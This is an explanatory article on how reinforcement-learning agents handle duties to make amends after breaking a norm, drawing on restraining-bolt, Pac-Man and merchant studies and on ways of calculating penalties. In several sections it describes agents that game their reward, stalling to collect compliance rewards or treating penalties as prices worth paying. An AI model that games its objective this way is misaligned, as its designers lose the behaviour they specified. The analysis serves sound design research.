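Suppose you promise on Monday to help a friend on Friday, and you will see her on Saturday, when you can apologise if you didn't help. In a logic proposed by Carmo and Jones, apologising becomes your actual duty as soon as you decide to break the promise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this decision should not cancel the duty to keep the promise, because you can still change your mind.

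An agent that compares the runs still open to it avoids this problem. Until Friday, it can keep the promise at a cost of 0, whatever it has been planning to do. After Friday, the lowest possible cost is $p$, and it has to apologise to achieve this.

Chisholm's example is more difficult because Jones has to decide whether to tell his neighbours before he knows whether he will get there. Suppose he sets out with probability $x$ of arriving. Failing to help costs $p$, raising false hopes costs another $q$, and turning up unannounced costs $r$. His expected costs are

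$$\text{telling: } (1-x)(p+q), \qquad \text{not telling: } (1-x)\,p + x\,r.$$

He should therefore tell them if $x\,r$ is greater than $(1-x)\,q$. If $q$ and $r$ are equal, he should tell them when he is more likely than not to arrive. The four formulas do not settle whether he should tell them, because they specify only what he should do if he goes and what he should do if he doesn't.

The designer also has to decide what happens when the agent is late in making amends. If the agent incurs a cost $q$ only once, for not apologising on Saturday, it has no further reason to apologise on Sunday, but it does if it incurs $q$ every day until it apologises. Measuring violation by the minimum-cost erasure can remove that reason, because erasing the broken promise removes the need for an apology, just as erasing the flood alarm allowed the robot to keep wading.

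### When the task pays more than the penalty

The ranking of 0, $p$ and $p+q$ leaves out what the agent earns from its task. If the goods are worth $g$ at the market, surrendering them costs the merchant $g$ and keeping them costs $q$, so the merchant will surrender them only if $q$ is greater than $g$.

Suppose a shortcut through danger would earn it an extra $b$. The merchant takes the shortcut if

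$$b > p + \min(q, g).$$

Let $p$ be 5, $q$ be 3, $g$ be 4 and $b$ be 10. The merchant takes the shortcut and keeps its goods, for a net gain of 2. If the designer raises $q$ to 6, the merchant still takes the shortcut but surrenders the goods, for a net gain of 1. If the designer instead leaves $q$ at 3 and raises $p$ to 8, the merchant stays out of danger, but it will still keep its goods where the only road leads through danger.

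A value of $q$ that works for one load can also fail for another. With $q$ at 6, a merchant surrenders goods worth 4 but keeps goods worth 7, so a merchant with more to surrender is less likely to make amends.

One reply is to rank the norms above the task. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* describes a Pac-Man agent that learns separate estimates for violations and for its score in the game. One version combines the two estimates in a weighted sum, and another compares violations first. Both versions learned the same policy in the test. If the merchant compared violations first, $g$ would be irrelevant, and the merchant would surrender the goods for any positive $q$.

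Designers can also look for penalties large enough to enforce a strict order among norms. According to Neufeld et al. (2026), a 2025 algorithm can calculate these penalties, but only if the agent has fairly few states and actions.

### Many small violations against one grave one

Adding penalties causes trouble when an agent can commit the same offence more than once. Two gentle murders cost $2p$ and one brutal murder costs $p+q$, so if $q$ is greater than $p$, the agent would rather kill two people gently than one person brutally. More generally, $n$ brutal murders cost less than $n+1$ gentle ones only if

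$$n(p+q) < (n+1)\,p, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q < \frac{p}{n}.$$

The penalty for brutality must therefore be much smaller than the penalty for killing, but larger than anything the agent could gain by being brutal.

Hatschka and colleagues let the designer choose whether violations add up in this way. The designer assigns norms to ranked levels, much as in a prioritized safety specification, and gives them weights within each level. Violating three obligations of weight $k$ can then count as much as violating one of weight $3k$ on the same level, which is useful if several minor duties together matter as much as a serious one. If no number of minor violations should ever outweigh a grave one, the designer puts the graver norm on a higher level.

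In the gentle murder case, the number of killings belongs on the higher level and the number of brutal killings on the lower, so two gentle murders are always worse than one brutal one. For someone who has already killed, gentle and brutal killings count the same on the higher level, but the gentle one is still better because of the lower level.

Priority levels can discourage an agent from making amends, however, if doing so prolongs the original violation. Suppose the merchant can either flee at once with its goods or spend one more step in danger to hand them over. If the planner minimizes steps in danger first and failures to surrender second, fleeing scores (1, 1) and staying scores (2, 0), so the merchant flees. That may be sensible with bandits, but under a similar ranking, a car that had hit someone on a road where stopping is forbidden would drive on.

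### Is a penalty permission to pay?

A library requires borrowers to return books by the due date and to pay a fine if they don't. Some borrowers may treat the fine as the price of keeping a book longer. An agent that maximises reward minus penalties treats every prohibition this way. It breaks a rule whenever the extra reward exceeds the penalty, without distinguishing a violation from a purchase.

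Neufeld distinguishes two kinds of contrary-to-duty obligation. In a compensatory case, as in many legal settings, the agent may in theory break the duty as often as it likes if it makes amends each time. In a sub-ideal case, such as gentle murder, the agent should still avoid the violation whenever it can. A designer who uses two penalties can set $p$ to zero in the first case and above zero in the second, so that $p$ measures the wrong that remains after amends. But if the agent gains more than $p$ by breaking the duty, it will still act as though it had permission.

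One defence of penalties is that they may be part of what an obligation is. In the 1950s, Alan Ross Anderson proposed defining obligation by sanction (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* dates his work to 1956 and a similar proposal by Stig Kanger to 1957). In Anderson's definition, "$A$ is obligatory" means that, necessarily, if $A$ is not the case, there is a sanction:

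$$O\,A \;=\; \Box(\neg A \to S).$$

$S$ can mean that someone has broken a requirement during the run, without implying that anyone may break it by paying a fine.

However, a single sanction cannot handle duties to make amends. Let $k$ mean that you keep your promise and $a$ that you apologise. The duty to keep the promise becomes $\Box(\neg k \to S)$, and the duty to apologise if you break it becomes $\Box((\neg k \text{ and } \neg a) \to S)$. The first formula implies the second, so the second is redundant, just as the merchant's second rule was redundant given "always not $d$". Assigning a penalty $p$ for breaking the promise and a further penalty $q$ for then failing to apologise amounts to Anderson's definition with sanctions of different sizes.

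Even so, the penalties do not show that amends are owed for an earlier wrong. "If in danger, surrender the goods" is logically equivalent to the ordinary prohibition "never be in danger with goods", and both give the same penalty $q$ and the same behaviour. The difference matters if the designer later allows merchants into dangerous areas. The duty to make amends for entering would then lapse, because entering would no longer be a violation, but a ban on carrying goods there would remain.

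LTL cannot state obligations directly either. Neufeld and colleagues prove that no LTL operator can both mean "$A$ is obligatory" and be true of exactly the runs that comply. If $A$ is surrendering the goods, the operator's negation means that the merchant may keep them. No run can violate a permission, so every run would have to satisfy the negation. A run that complied with the obligation would then satisfy both the operator and its negation, which is impossible.

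Some logics represent compensation for a violation explicitly. Neufeld's dissertation describes a compensation operator that Guido Governatori defined in 2015 for a puzzle in which one act compensates for violating a prohibition. The resulting formula accepts runs that obey the prohibition and runs that violate it but compensate. Governatori's LTL version of the whole puzzle still gave the wrong results, which Neufeld attributes to its translation of "permitted" as "eventually". Alechina, Dastani and Logan later found LTL formulas that correctly describe the puzzle's fully compliant and weakly compliant runs.

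Unlike a penalty, the operator records which act makes up for which violation. But it accepts both kinds of run, so it suits the library fine better than gentle murder. To discourage murder as well as brutality, a designer would still have to rank the accepted runs.

### Checking the policy instead

A designer can also find the agent's best policy and check what it does after a violation. In the logic of *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, an agent ought to ensure something if every optimal policy guarantees it. The checking program finds an optimal policy, removes the actions that policy doesn't take from the model, and calculates whether the required outcome is likely enough.

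To check a contrary-to-duty obligation, the program starts from a state where the agent has already broken its duty. In the paper's example, a drone flies across a windy grid where each move works as intended 70% of the time. A large reward at a checkpoint gives the drone the duty to reach the checkpoint on its next move with probability at least 0.7. If it slips north towards a playground, it ought to return to its starting cell on the following move with probability at least 0.6. The researchers forced the drone north and verified the obligation from there.

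This directly tests whether the agent has useful guidance after a violation, even in situations that rarely come up in training. The paper reports only this one small example of a contrary-to-duty obligation. On a much larger model, with 50,000 states and more than three million transitions, checking each ordinary obligation took about 25 seconds.

The logic derives obligations from the reward, so it cannot show that the reward is right. If the merchant's goods are worth more than $q$, its optimal policy is to keep them, and the check will find that it has no obligation to surrender them. The designer can at least learn from this that $q$ is too small. The paper also has a method for changing a policy until it meets an obligation. This method raised the drone's probability of avoiding the playground to the required 75%, but lowered its expected reward from 142 to just under 120. The researchers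 did not try the method on contrary-to-duty obligations.

Another of their tests shows that such obligations can require memory. The drone could fly over the playground if it also visited the checkpoint, where someone would inspect its cargo. But its policy depended only on its current location, so it could not switch to a faster route after the inspection. An agent with such a policy could not apologise on Saturday for a promise it broke on Friday unless its state on Saturday recorded the broken promise.

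## Does a learner that has broken a rule learn to behave better afterwards?

The learners in these studies train for thousands of episodes, or millions of steps in the largest study, and then follow a fixed policy. A violation after training does not change that policy, but training can produce a policy that already includes good choices for the situations that follow a violation.

A learner that has broken a rule will learn to behave better afterwards only if its remaining options differ in value and are ranked as whoever wrote the norms would want. The learner must also still have enough reason to avoid the first violation. A single penalty for entering the rejecting sink can meet only this last condition.

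### Penalising violations instead of rewarding compliance

The restraining bolt of De Giacomo and colleagues, named after a device that makes droids obey in *Star Wars*, rewards a learner whenever its run satisfies an LTLf formula. In 2024 Neufeld and colleagues turned this round, because agents that earned rewards for compliance had stalled to collect more of them. Their normative restraining bolt is a list of pairs $(\psi_i, -r_i)$. Each formula $\psi_i$ describes how an agent can break one norm, and $r_i$ is a positive number. Each formula has its own automaton, which enters an accepting state when the agent breaks the norm. The learner's reward for a step is then

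$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) - \sum_{i \,:\, \text{norm } i \text{ broken at this step}} r_i.$$

The formula depends on the kind of duty:

| Kind of duty | What the agent must do | Violation condition |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | *duty* whenever *trigger* is true | eventually (*trigger* and not *duty*) |
| Maintenance | keep *duty* true from *trigger* until *deadline* | eventually (*trigger* and (not *deadline* until not *duty*)) |
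| Achievement | make *duty* true at least once after *trigger* and before *deadline* | eventually (*trigger* and (not *duty* until *deadline*)) |

The delivery robot's ban on water is an immediate duty that always applies. "After the flood alarm, stay dry until the all-clear" is a maintenance duty. "After the flood alarm, report to the desk before the doors lock" is an achievement duty. The formulas can also mention actions. The merchant's duty to surrender its goods requires this, because being in a dangerous area does not show whether the merchant is handing anything over.

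### Returning the automaton to an earlier state

Once a run satisfies a condition that begins with "eventually", the condition stays satisfied. The automaton would therefore stay in its accepting state and apply the penalty $r$ at every later step, which is the same problem as with the rejecting sink. Neufeld and colleagues prevent this by resetting the automaton as soon as it has applied the penalty. It returns to its initial state for immediate and achievement duties, and to the state it was in just before the violation for maintenance duties.

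Suppose the delivery robot is at step 2, in its first puddle, and has already paid for that wet step. Going straight on involves two more wet steps, and the dry detour costs $g$ in task reward. If $R$ is the task reward for going straight on, then without discounting the two routes are worth:

| | Straight on | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| With the reset | $R - 2r$ | $R - g$ |
| Without the reset | $R - C$ | $R - g - C$ |

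Here $C$ is the penalty for all the remaining steps, which is the same on both routes if the episode has a fixed length. With the reset, the robot takes the detour when $2r$ is greater than $g$. If $g$ is 5, a penalty of 2 per wet step is too small, but 3 is enough. Without the reset, the robot never takes the detour if $g$ is positive.

The reset also makes learning easier. Afterwards, the robot's tile and automaton state are the same as if it had never been wet, so whatever it learned about staying dry still applies, and it does not need separate experience of every tile after a violation. But it also can't treat a tenth violation differently from a first, because its state doesn't record earlier ones. Penalties that rise with repetition would need a counter of past violations.

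For the one-off flood alarm, the maintenance reset keeps the automaton in the state "alarm has sounded". A robot that spends three steps in water therefore incurs a penalty of $3r$, and getting out always avoids further penalties. Returning to the initial state would not work, because the automaton would lose its record of the alarm.

The maintenance reset still fails in one case. If the robot is already in water when the alarm sounds, the trigger and the violation occur at the same step. The automaton then goes directly from its initial state to the accepting state, and the reset returns it to the initial state, which has no record of the alarm. The robot is penalized $r$ once and can then stay in the water without further penalty. The designer can avoid this by keeping *alarm* true until the all-clear.

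The reset ends an achievement duty. A robot that has not reported when the doors lock incurs the penalty $r$ and has no further duty to report until the next alarm, so reporting late has the same value as never reporting. This is sensible if a report is useless after the deadline. If a late report is still better than none, the designer has to add another duty that applies after the deadline.

### What the merchant learned

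The merchant collects its goods, wood and ore, on the way to the market. When bandits attack, it can fight, hand over its goods or try to escape, but escape always fails in these experiments. A merchant without norms takes the route with the most resources and fights its way through the dangerous areas.

Neufeld and colleagues then gave the merchant two norms, with penalties they found by trial and error: 5 for being in a dangerous area and 120 for failing to surrender the goods during an attack. They also made the merchant keep moving towards the market, which forced it through the first dangerous area. After 5,000 training episodes, it surrendered its goods there. Later, when it could choose, it went around the second dangerous area, although going through would have given it more resources.

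On this map, the merchant's options after its first violation differed in value, and it chose the ones its designers wanted. The evidence is one route through a small map with no random events, but the result does not depend on one particular pair of penalties. In 2025, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan repeated the test in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* with calculated penalties of 2.9 and 67.7 and got the same behaviour. In their 2026 work on Pac-Man, Neufeld and colleagues tested the merchant again, using an automated search that chose different penalties, and it learned the same policy.

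The 2025 paper also proves that, with resets, any policy that is best for every norm at once minimises the discounted number of violations of each norm. This holds from every state, including those the agent reaches by breaking a norm. With resets, each entry into an accepting state counts as one violation, and the learner's objective for a norm is minus the discounted number of these entries. Without resets, the same objective would count every step after the first violation, whatever the agent did in those steps.

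The result assumes that the norms do not conflict. When they do, Neufeld and colleagues rank them and use a lexicographic order. Because the count discounts later violations, an agent can put off violations and commit more of them later while still meeting the guarantee.

### Did the reset make the difference?

Neufeld and colleagues argue in a single sentence that, without resets, the merchant would have disobeyed at the second dangerous area. Neither they nor the two later papers report a run without resets.

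The argument also overlooks the surrender rule. Without resets, the automaton for the danger rule would already be in its accepting state, so entering the second area would add nothing to that penalty. But the merchant complied with the surrender rule in the first area, so the automaton for that rule would still be in its initial state. Entering the second area would mean either giving up the goods collected since the first or incurring a further penalty of at least 120, which alone might have kept the merchant out.

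Some indirect evidence suggests that the duty to surrender alone would not have kept the merchant out of the second area. Neufeld and colleagues worked out by hand the route of a merchant bound only by that duty, and it went through both areas. The 2025 calculation, which searched for the smallest penalties that produce the desired behaviour, also supports this. The merchant cannot avoid the first area, so the danger penalty can affect its route only at the second. If the duty to surrender had been enough to keep it out, the calculated danger penalty should have been close to zero. It was 2.9, although part of that may be a safety margin that the method adds.

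Another test from 2025 had no duty to surrender. The merchant's most important norm was to reach the market before sunset, with a penalty of 15.5, and the other was to avoid danger, with a penalty of 57.5. With only the danger norm, the merchant circled near its home until the episode timed out. With both norms and 10,000 training episodes, it went through the first dangerous area and around the second. It therefore avoided the second area without a duty to surrender. The deadline might be the reason, since in the 2024 study a merchant with only a sunset deadline also chose a shorter and less profitable route.

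Training the same merchant with the resets switched off would settle the question. The 2024 version learned a table of Q-values in 5,000 episodes, so the experiment should take little compute.

### Counting the norms that a step breaks

Counting violations guides a learner after it breaks a rule, without temporal automata. At each step, a theorem prover determines which norms the agent's action breaks in its current situation. The learner keeps separate estimates of future violations and task reward, and compares actions by violations first.

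*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* describes an earlier version, in which every step that broke a norm had the same penalty, however many norms it broke. The prover checked each step independently of earlier ones, so there was no sink, and a merchant trained this way went around the second dangerous area even though it had fought in the first. It fought there because fighting was more profitable than surrendering and had the same penalty, although fighting broke two norms and surrendering broke one.

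Violation counting also tallies the norms that each action breaks. The agent first finds the actions that lead to the fewest expected bad steps from then on. Among these, it keeps the ones that break the fewest norms immediately, then picks the most profitable. With violation counting, the merchant surrendered its goods in the first area and still avoided the second. The two runs used the same map and norms, so they show that grading changed what the merchant did after a violation. They do not test resets, because neither method needs them.

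Another test used a map with four dangerous areas. If the merchant avoided the second, it would later have to go through two more. It chose to enter the second, and surrendered its goods in each dangerous area it passed through. Entering the second area is the right choice if the aim is to minimise the number of violations, but someone who thinks it worse to enter danger by choice than by necessity might disagree.

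Giving priority to the number of bad steps can discourage a learner from making amends, as strict priority levels can. If handing over its goods took an extra step in danger, a merchant would flee with them instead. Under the 2024 penalties of 5 and 120, the total penalty would be 125 for fleeing and 10 for handing over the goods. The theorem prover also cannot handle duties with deadlines, unlike restraining bolts.

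*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) also keeps separate estimates for violations and reward, and gives a made-up example of a car that may neither stop on the road nor speed. Stopping is worth 100 in reward and −1 in violations, speeding at 70 km/h is worth 80 and −1, and driving at 50 km/h is worth 60 and 0. A car that puts avoiding violations first drives at 50. But if it could only stop or speed, the violation estimates would tie and it would stop, because stopping has the higher reward, even if stopping were more dangerous.

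### Giving up a turn in Pac-Man

The 2026 study by Neufeld and colleagues is much larger. Pac-Man moves through a maze of 5 by 18 squares with 55 food pellets worth 10 points each. Two ghosts wander at random, and colliding with one normally ends the game and subtracts 500 points. After Pac-Man eats one of two power pellets, it can briefly eat the ghosts for 200 points each. Clearing the maze earns 500 points, and every step subtracts 1.

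The researchers combined four norms into six sets, which they call norm bases:

| Norm base | No eating ghosts | Blue ghosts allowed | Eat a ghost before reaching 100 points | Stop for a turn after eating one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | yes | | | |
| Vegetarian | yes | yes | | |
| Hungry | | | yes | |
| HungryVegan | yes | | yes | |
| HungryVegetarian | yes | yes | yes | |
| HungryPenaltyVegan | yes | | yes | yes |

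In HungryVegan, the duty to eat a ghost outranks the ban on eating ghosts, so Pac-Man should eat one ghost and no more. HungryPenaltyVegan adds a contrary-to-duty obligation to give up a turn after eating each ghost.

Two kinds of neural-network learner played under each norm base and without norms. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates Q-values with a network instead of a table, while proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy directly, in small steps. For each combination, the researchers trained 20 policies and tested each one on 10,000 games. The results most relevant to behaviour after a violation are these averages per game:

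| Norm base | Learner | Ghosts eaten | Failures to stop | Deadlines missed | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | DQN | 3.71 | 3.43 | 0.65 | 84% |
| No norms | PPO | 3.64 | 3.39 | 0.73 | 85% |
| Vegan | DQN | 0.0089 | | | 93% |
| Vegan | PPO | 0.0048 | | | 89% |
| HungryVegan | DQN | 0.09 | | 0.41 | 18% |
| HungryVegan | PPO | 1.03 | | 0.04 | 82% |
| HungryPenaltyVegan | DQN | 0.86 | 0.0 | 0.12 | 77% |
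| HungryPenaltyVegan | PPO | 1.10 | 0.0032 | 0.03 | 90% |

Agents with the duty to stop after eating a ghost almost always obeyed it. They had fewer failures partly because they ate fewer ghosts, but they also failed less often per ghost eaten. Without norms, DQN agents failed to stop after about 92% of the ghosts they ate and PPO agents after about 93%. With the duty, the rates were zero for DQN and about 0.3% for PPO.

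This duty is easy to learn because Pac-Man can comply at once, and a turn takes only one point off the score. The researchers looked for penalties between 50 and 5,000 points, so even the smallest was 50 times that loss. The merchant's surrender is a better test of whether a learner will make amends when it has to give up a lot to do so, although the map is far simpler.

Pac-Man's behavior after eating one ghost shows more clearly whether an agent avoids repeating a violation. Under HungryVegan, the PPO agents ate more than one ghost in only 5.6% of games, although each game offers up to four and stopping at one could mean giving up as much as 600 points. The agents usually met the higher-ranked duty with one violation and then went back to obeying the ban, as the delivery robot should after its first puddle.

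DQN did badly on the same norm base. It won 18% of its games and had an average score of 44, compared with 1,490 without norms. It ate a ghost in fewer than one game in ten and missed the deadline in only 41% of games. In at least half the games it did neither, which is possible only if the game ended before Pac-Man reached 100 points. The low number of missed deadlines is therefore partly due to Pac-Man scoring so little.

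DQN did much better under HungryPenaltyVegan, although the additional duty to stop for a turn should not make it easier to meet a deadline. The two norm bases had different penalties, which the researchers had chosen using PPO, so comparing the two rows does not show what that duty changed.

### Does the first violation still cost enough?

A reset can weaken deterrence if the designer leaves the penalty unchanged. Suppose the penalty $r$ is 1 and the delivery robot can gain 3 by wading for one step, with four steps left in the episode afterwards. The robot would stay dry without a reset, because it would lose 1 at each of the five steps, but it wades with a reset because it loses only 1 in total. A penalty above 3 restores the deterrent and still gives the robot a reason to leave the water if it gets wet anyway.

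The Vegan results show that repeated penalties can deter a first violation very well. DQN agents ate 0.24% as many ghosts as they did without norms, and PPO agents ate 0.13% as many. Their scores fell by more than 40%, mainly because ghosts are worth so many points, but they won slightly more games.

It is less clear whether a duty to make amends weakens the original ban. With PPO, Pac-Man ate 1.03 ghosts per game before the researchers added the duty to stop and 1.10 after. They tested that duty only in a norm base that also required Pac-Man to eat a ghost. Testing the ban and the duty to stop without the requirement to eat a ghost would show whether Pac-Man eats ghosts anyway and accepts the lost turn in exchange.

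*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) describes a much harsher deterrent. Its method uses automata called reward monitors, which track the run and reward the learner according to how well it satisfies a set of formulas. In the paper's tests, agents learned at least as well with these graded monitors as with all-or-nothing ones. But once the agent violates a safety property, the monitor for that property can block the rewards from all the other monitors indefinitely. If a wet step did this to the delivery robot, the robot would have a strong reason to stay dry at first. After a wet step, it could no longer earn even the graded rewards for the rest of the task, so it would have no reason to do anything in particular.

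### Accidents, more norms and real tasks

In the merchant tests and the Pac-Man games with conflicting norms, the agent had to break a norm to do what its designers wanted, so it could plan for the violation. Accidental violations are harder to handle because they can leave an agent in situations it has rarely seen. Pac-Man ate few ghosts under the Vegan norms, and it may have eaten some of them by accident, but the study does not report what it did next in those games. A better test would push a trained agent into a violation and compare its next actions with those of an agent trained without resets.

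No Pac-Man agent had more than three norms, and even three can be difficult to balance. Under HungryVegetarian, Pac-Man can meet its deadline without breaking the ban by eating a blue ghost. Yet the PPO agents ate 0.40 forbidden ghosts per game, probably in part because they had trouble telling the ghosts apart. The DQN agents ate 0.21, and a different choice of penalties reduced this to 0.05. Neufeld and colleagues expect their method to work with more norms and plan to try it on driving, but so far they have tested it only in games.

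The agents also received correct information about when they had broken a norm. A robot in a real building would have to recognise water from its sensors, and errors would lead to missed or undeserved penalties. The researchers trained DQN agents on images of the maze, and these learned to avoid ghosts, but they still received the automaton states directly. Training on images failed for the norm bases that combined a ban on ghosts with a duty to eat one, including the only norm base with the duty to stop.

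Few results from other methods can be compared with these. Two earlier Pac-Man systems had 0.06 and 0.19 violations per game under the Vegan norms, against 0.005 for PPO with a restraining bolt. But the earlier systems handle only maintenance duties, so they could not be tested on giving up a turn. *Built to Behave* (Tulcan, 2026) compares four versions of the restraining bolt on case studies that include contrary-to-duty obligations. One new version permits a violation whenever the values behind the norm justify it. An agent of this kind might have no duty to make amends after a justified violation, so its designer would also have to decide which violations require them.

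## How are the penalties chosen, and how can they mislead a learner?

The merchant's first penalties, 5 for entering danger and 120 for keeping its goods, were chosen by trial and error, and the norms provide no basis for either number. A learner can pick up behavior its designer didn't intend if a penalty is too small, too large or attached to the wrong event, so researchers have looked for ways to calculate penalties or search for them automatically.

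### Why compliance earns nothing

Rewarding a learner for keeping a norm differs from penalising it for breaking one when the learner can affect how long an episode lasts. In 2024 Neufeld and colleagues showed this with a merchant on a small map containing one dangerous area, one rock and one tree. The merchant earns 50 points for each resource it extracts and 100 for each one it delivers to the market. The only norm forbids taking wood, and the merchant receives a reward $r$ for every step on which it complies.

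The merchant starts in the dangerous area. It can fight its way out, or keep trying to escape, which never works. After 15 attempts it has taken all the damage it can and loses 50 points. These are three of its plans:

| Plan | Task reward | Compliance reward |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the wood, sell the ore | $50\gamma^2 + 100\gamma^{10}$ | $r(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^9)$ |
| Take the wood, sell both | $50\gamma^2 + 50\gamma^4 + 200\gamma^{10}$ | $r(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^9) - r\gamma^4$ |
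| Keep trying to escape | $-50\gamma^{15}$ | $r(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{14})$ |

The designer wants the first plan. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it beats the second plan only if

$$r > 50 + 100\gamma^6 \approx 103.1,$$

and it beats the third only if

$$r < \frac{50 + 100\gamma^8 + 50\gamma^{13}}{\gamma^8\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \gamma^4)} \approx 60.0.$$

No reward meets both conditions. If the reward is below about 73.6, the merchant takes the wood, and if it is higher, the merchant stays in the dangerous area to collect rewards for not taking any. By the same formulas, any reward between about 76 and 123 would meet both conditions if the discount factor $\gamma$ were 0.8. But the designer may already have tuned $\gamma$ for the task.

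The calculation assumes that taking the wood forfeits the compliance reward for one step only. Under the ordinary automaton for "always", the merchant would forfeit it for the rest of the trip, and the lower limit would drop to about 22.0. But if the merchant can also fail to escape a few times and then fight its way out, the upper limit drops from 60 to about 21.6. Above that, the merchant does better by delaying, because each step of delay earns it $r$ and reduces the value of everything that follows by only a tenth. The upper limit is then slightly below the lower one, so there is still no reward that works.

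With a penalty $r$ for taking wood and no reward for compliance, the lower limit is again 103.1, but there is no upper limit, because stalling is now worth about −10 and the first plan about 75, whatever the penalty. A reward of $r$ for each compliant step is the same as a reward of $r$ for every step plus a penalty of $r$ for every violation. The reward for every step, compliant or not, makes long episodes attractive.

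Normative restraining bolts use positive rewards only for permissions. For example, if the merchant is allowed to take wood when it isn't carrying any, the designer adds a reward that exactly cancels the penalty in that case.

### Calculating the smallest sufficient penalties

In an ordered normative restraining bolt, which Neufeld and colleagues introduced in 2025, the designer ranks the violation conditions and an algorithm chooses the penalties. The algorithm treats each norm as a separate objective, so every policy has one value for the expected discounted number of violations of each norm and another for the expected task reward.

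Suppose the delivery robot must arrive before the doors lock and, less importantly, must stay dry. Ignoring discounting, these are its routes:

| Route | Missed deadlines | Wet steps | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at home | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Detour after one wet step | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Detour after two wet steps | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Straight through | 0 | 3 | 14 |

The third route beats the second only if the penalty $w$ for a wet step is below 1, and beats the fourth only if $w$ is above 9, so it is never the best, whatever the penalty $d$ for missing the deadline. The other three routes are each best for some choice of penalties. Together they form the convex hull, the set of policies that a weighted sum can select.

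The algorithm finds this set with a variant of value iteration. Ordinary value iteration works out one number for each state from the numbers for the states that can follow it. The variant keeps a whole set of value lists for each state instead. From the hull, the algorithm picks the policy that comes first in the lexicographic order of the norms, here the detour after one wet step. It then looks for the smallest penalties that make this policy the best:

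$$\text{minimise } d + w \quad\text{subject to}\quad 4 - w \ge 14 - 3w + \varepsilon, \qquad 4 - w \ge -d + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small safety margin. This is a linear program, a standard kind of problem in which both the goal and the constraints are weighted sums. The first constraint puts $w$ just above 5, and the second then puts $d$ just above 1.

Neufeld and colleagues prove that a learner that maximises its reward under penalties calculated this way also follows the ranking of the norms, even when the norms conflict. The result assumes a finite model, and calculating the penalties requires the transition probabilities, although the learner itself does not need them.

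This is somewhat circular, because by the time the algorithm has computed the penalties, it has already found the policy that the learner is supposed to discover. The penalties are more useful when the environment's designer and the learner's owner are different people, which is how *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, an earlier paper with a similar method, presents the problem.

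The calculation can also take a lot of time and memory. In the worst case, the number of policies in the hull grows exponentially with the number of states, and each norm multiplies the number of states by the size of its automaton. For the merchant with a deadline and a ban on danger, the calculation took about 2.5 hours on one processor core. In 2026 Neufeld and colleagues reported that finding weights for these two norms required up to 256 GB of memory. The other case studies were much less demanding and ran on a machine with 16 GB.

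### Changing the norms later

The learner keeps a separate estimate of future violations for each norm, so a designer can suspend a norm by setting its penalty to zero and restore it later. In the third 2025 case study, the merchant was not allowed to take wood for the first 15 steps, but after that it could take wood if it wasn't carrying any. The calculated penalty was 88.1, and the exception carried an equal reward. The merchant passed the first tree, took wood from the second, and took no more.

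A change of norms may require a new linear program, though the hull stays the same. But the stored estimates describe what happens if the agent keeps following its old policy, so its choices after a change may not be the best under the new norms. The designer also has to keep a ban and its exceptions together. If someone suspended the ban on wood but left its exception in force, the merchant would earn 88.1 every time it took wood under the exception.

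### A smaller penalty for the more important norm

In the delivery robot's example, the deadline outranks staying dry but has the smaller penalty. The merchant's calculated penalties have the same pattern, with 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering danger. This is probably because the merchant already wants to reach the market to sell its goods. The deadline penalty only has to make up the difference between the value of the trip and the penalty for crossing the first dangerous area.

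This is harmless as long as the agent follows the policy for which the algorithm chose the penalties, but it matters in situations that the policy never reaches. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that ranks safety above comfort and comfort above reaching its destination. Running into a pedestrian and driving over a bumpy area each have a basic penalty of 10. The hull contained 14 policies, and the best of them reached the destination without doing either. The smallest sufficient weights were 0.55 for safety and 0.75 for comfort.

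Hitting a pedestrian therefore subtracts 5.5 and driving over a bump subtracts 7.5. On the training map this makes no difference, because the car can avoid both. If it had to do one or the other, with nothing else at stake, it would hit the pedestrian. Weights like these guarantee only which policy ranks first, not the order of the rest. To get sensible behaviour when a violation is unavoidable, a designer could also add constraints that rank the other policies, or use larger weights, such as the exact weights for whole-number violations.

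A similar gap affects an agent that breaks a rule by accident. The proof for ordered bolts uses constraints for every state, but Neufeld and colleagues suggest including only the states where an episode can begin, and their implementation does this. The merchant's best route passes through the first dangerous area, so the penalties still work after that violation. But an accident can take an agent to a state that its best route never visits, where the penalties may not work.

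Suppose the delivery robot loses 3 units of task reward by staying dry from the start, but avoids three wet steps. A penalty just above 1 per wet step is enough to keep it dry. If someone then pushes it into a puddle where taking the dry way out loses 5 units of reward and avoids two wet steps, the robot will keep wading unless the penalty is above 2.5. Constraints for every state would have covered this case, but they would have made the linear program much larger.

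### A related guarantee for several values

The 2023 paper also proves that suitable weights always exist in a finite model. Such a model has a finite number of fixed policies. With two objectives, there is therefore a smallest amount by which any suboptimal policy falls short on the more important one, and a largest amount that a policy can gain on the other. If the weight on the more important objective, relative to the other, is greater than the ratio of that gain to that shortfall, no gain on the lesser objective can make up for a shortfall on the more important one. With more objectives, the same argument applies one level at a time. The proof is consistent with the result that no weights reproduce a strict order over a continuous range, because shortfalls there can be arbitrarily small.

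Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, also use multi-objective learning and linear programming, and show that the car's behaviour changes with the order of its values. These guarantees are closely related to the one for ordered bolts, which adapted the 2023 method. The main difference is that the bolts add automata, so they can handle duties that have deadlines or depend on earlier events.

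The 2023 framework also allows positive rewards for praiseworthy actions, which could bring back stalling. If the agent earns a reward each time it protects a forest and can do so repeatedly, a policy that postpones the task to protect more forest counts as more ethical by definition. The car avoids this because its safety and comfort rewards are never positive.

Computing time rises steeply with the number of values. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues measured it in 2023 on artificial grids with seven cells in each dimension:

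| Objectives | Average time to compute the hull |
|---|---|
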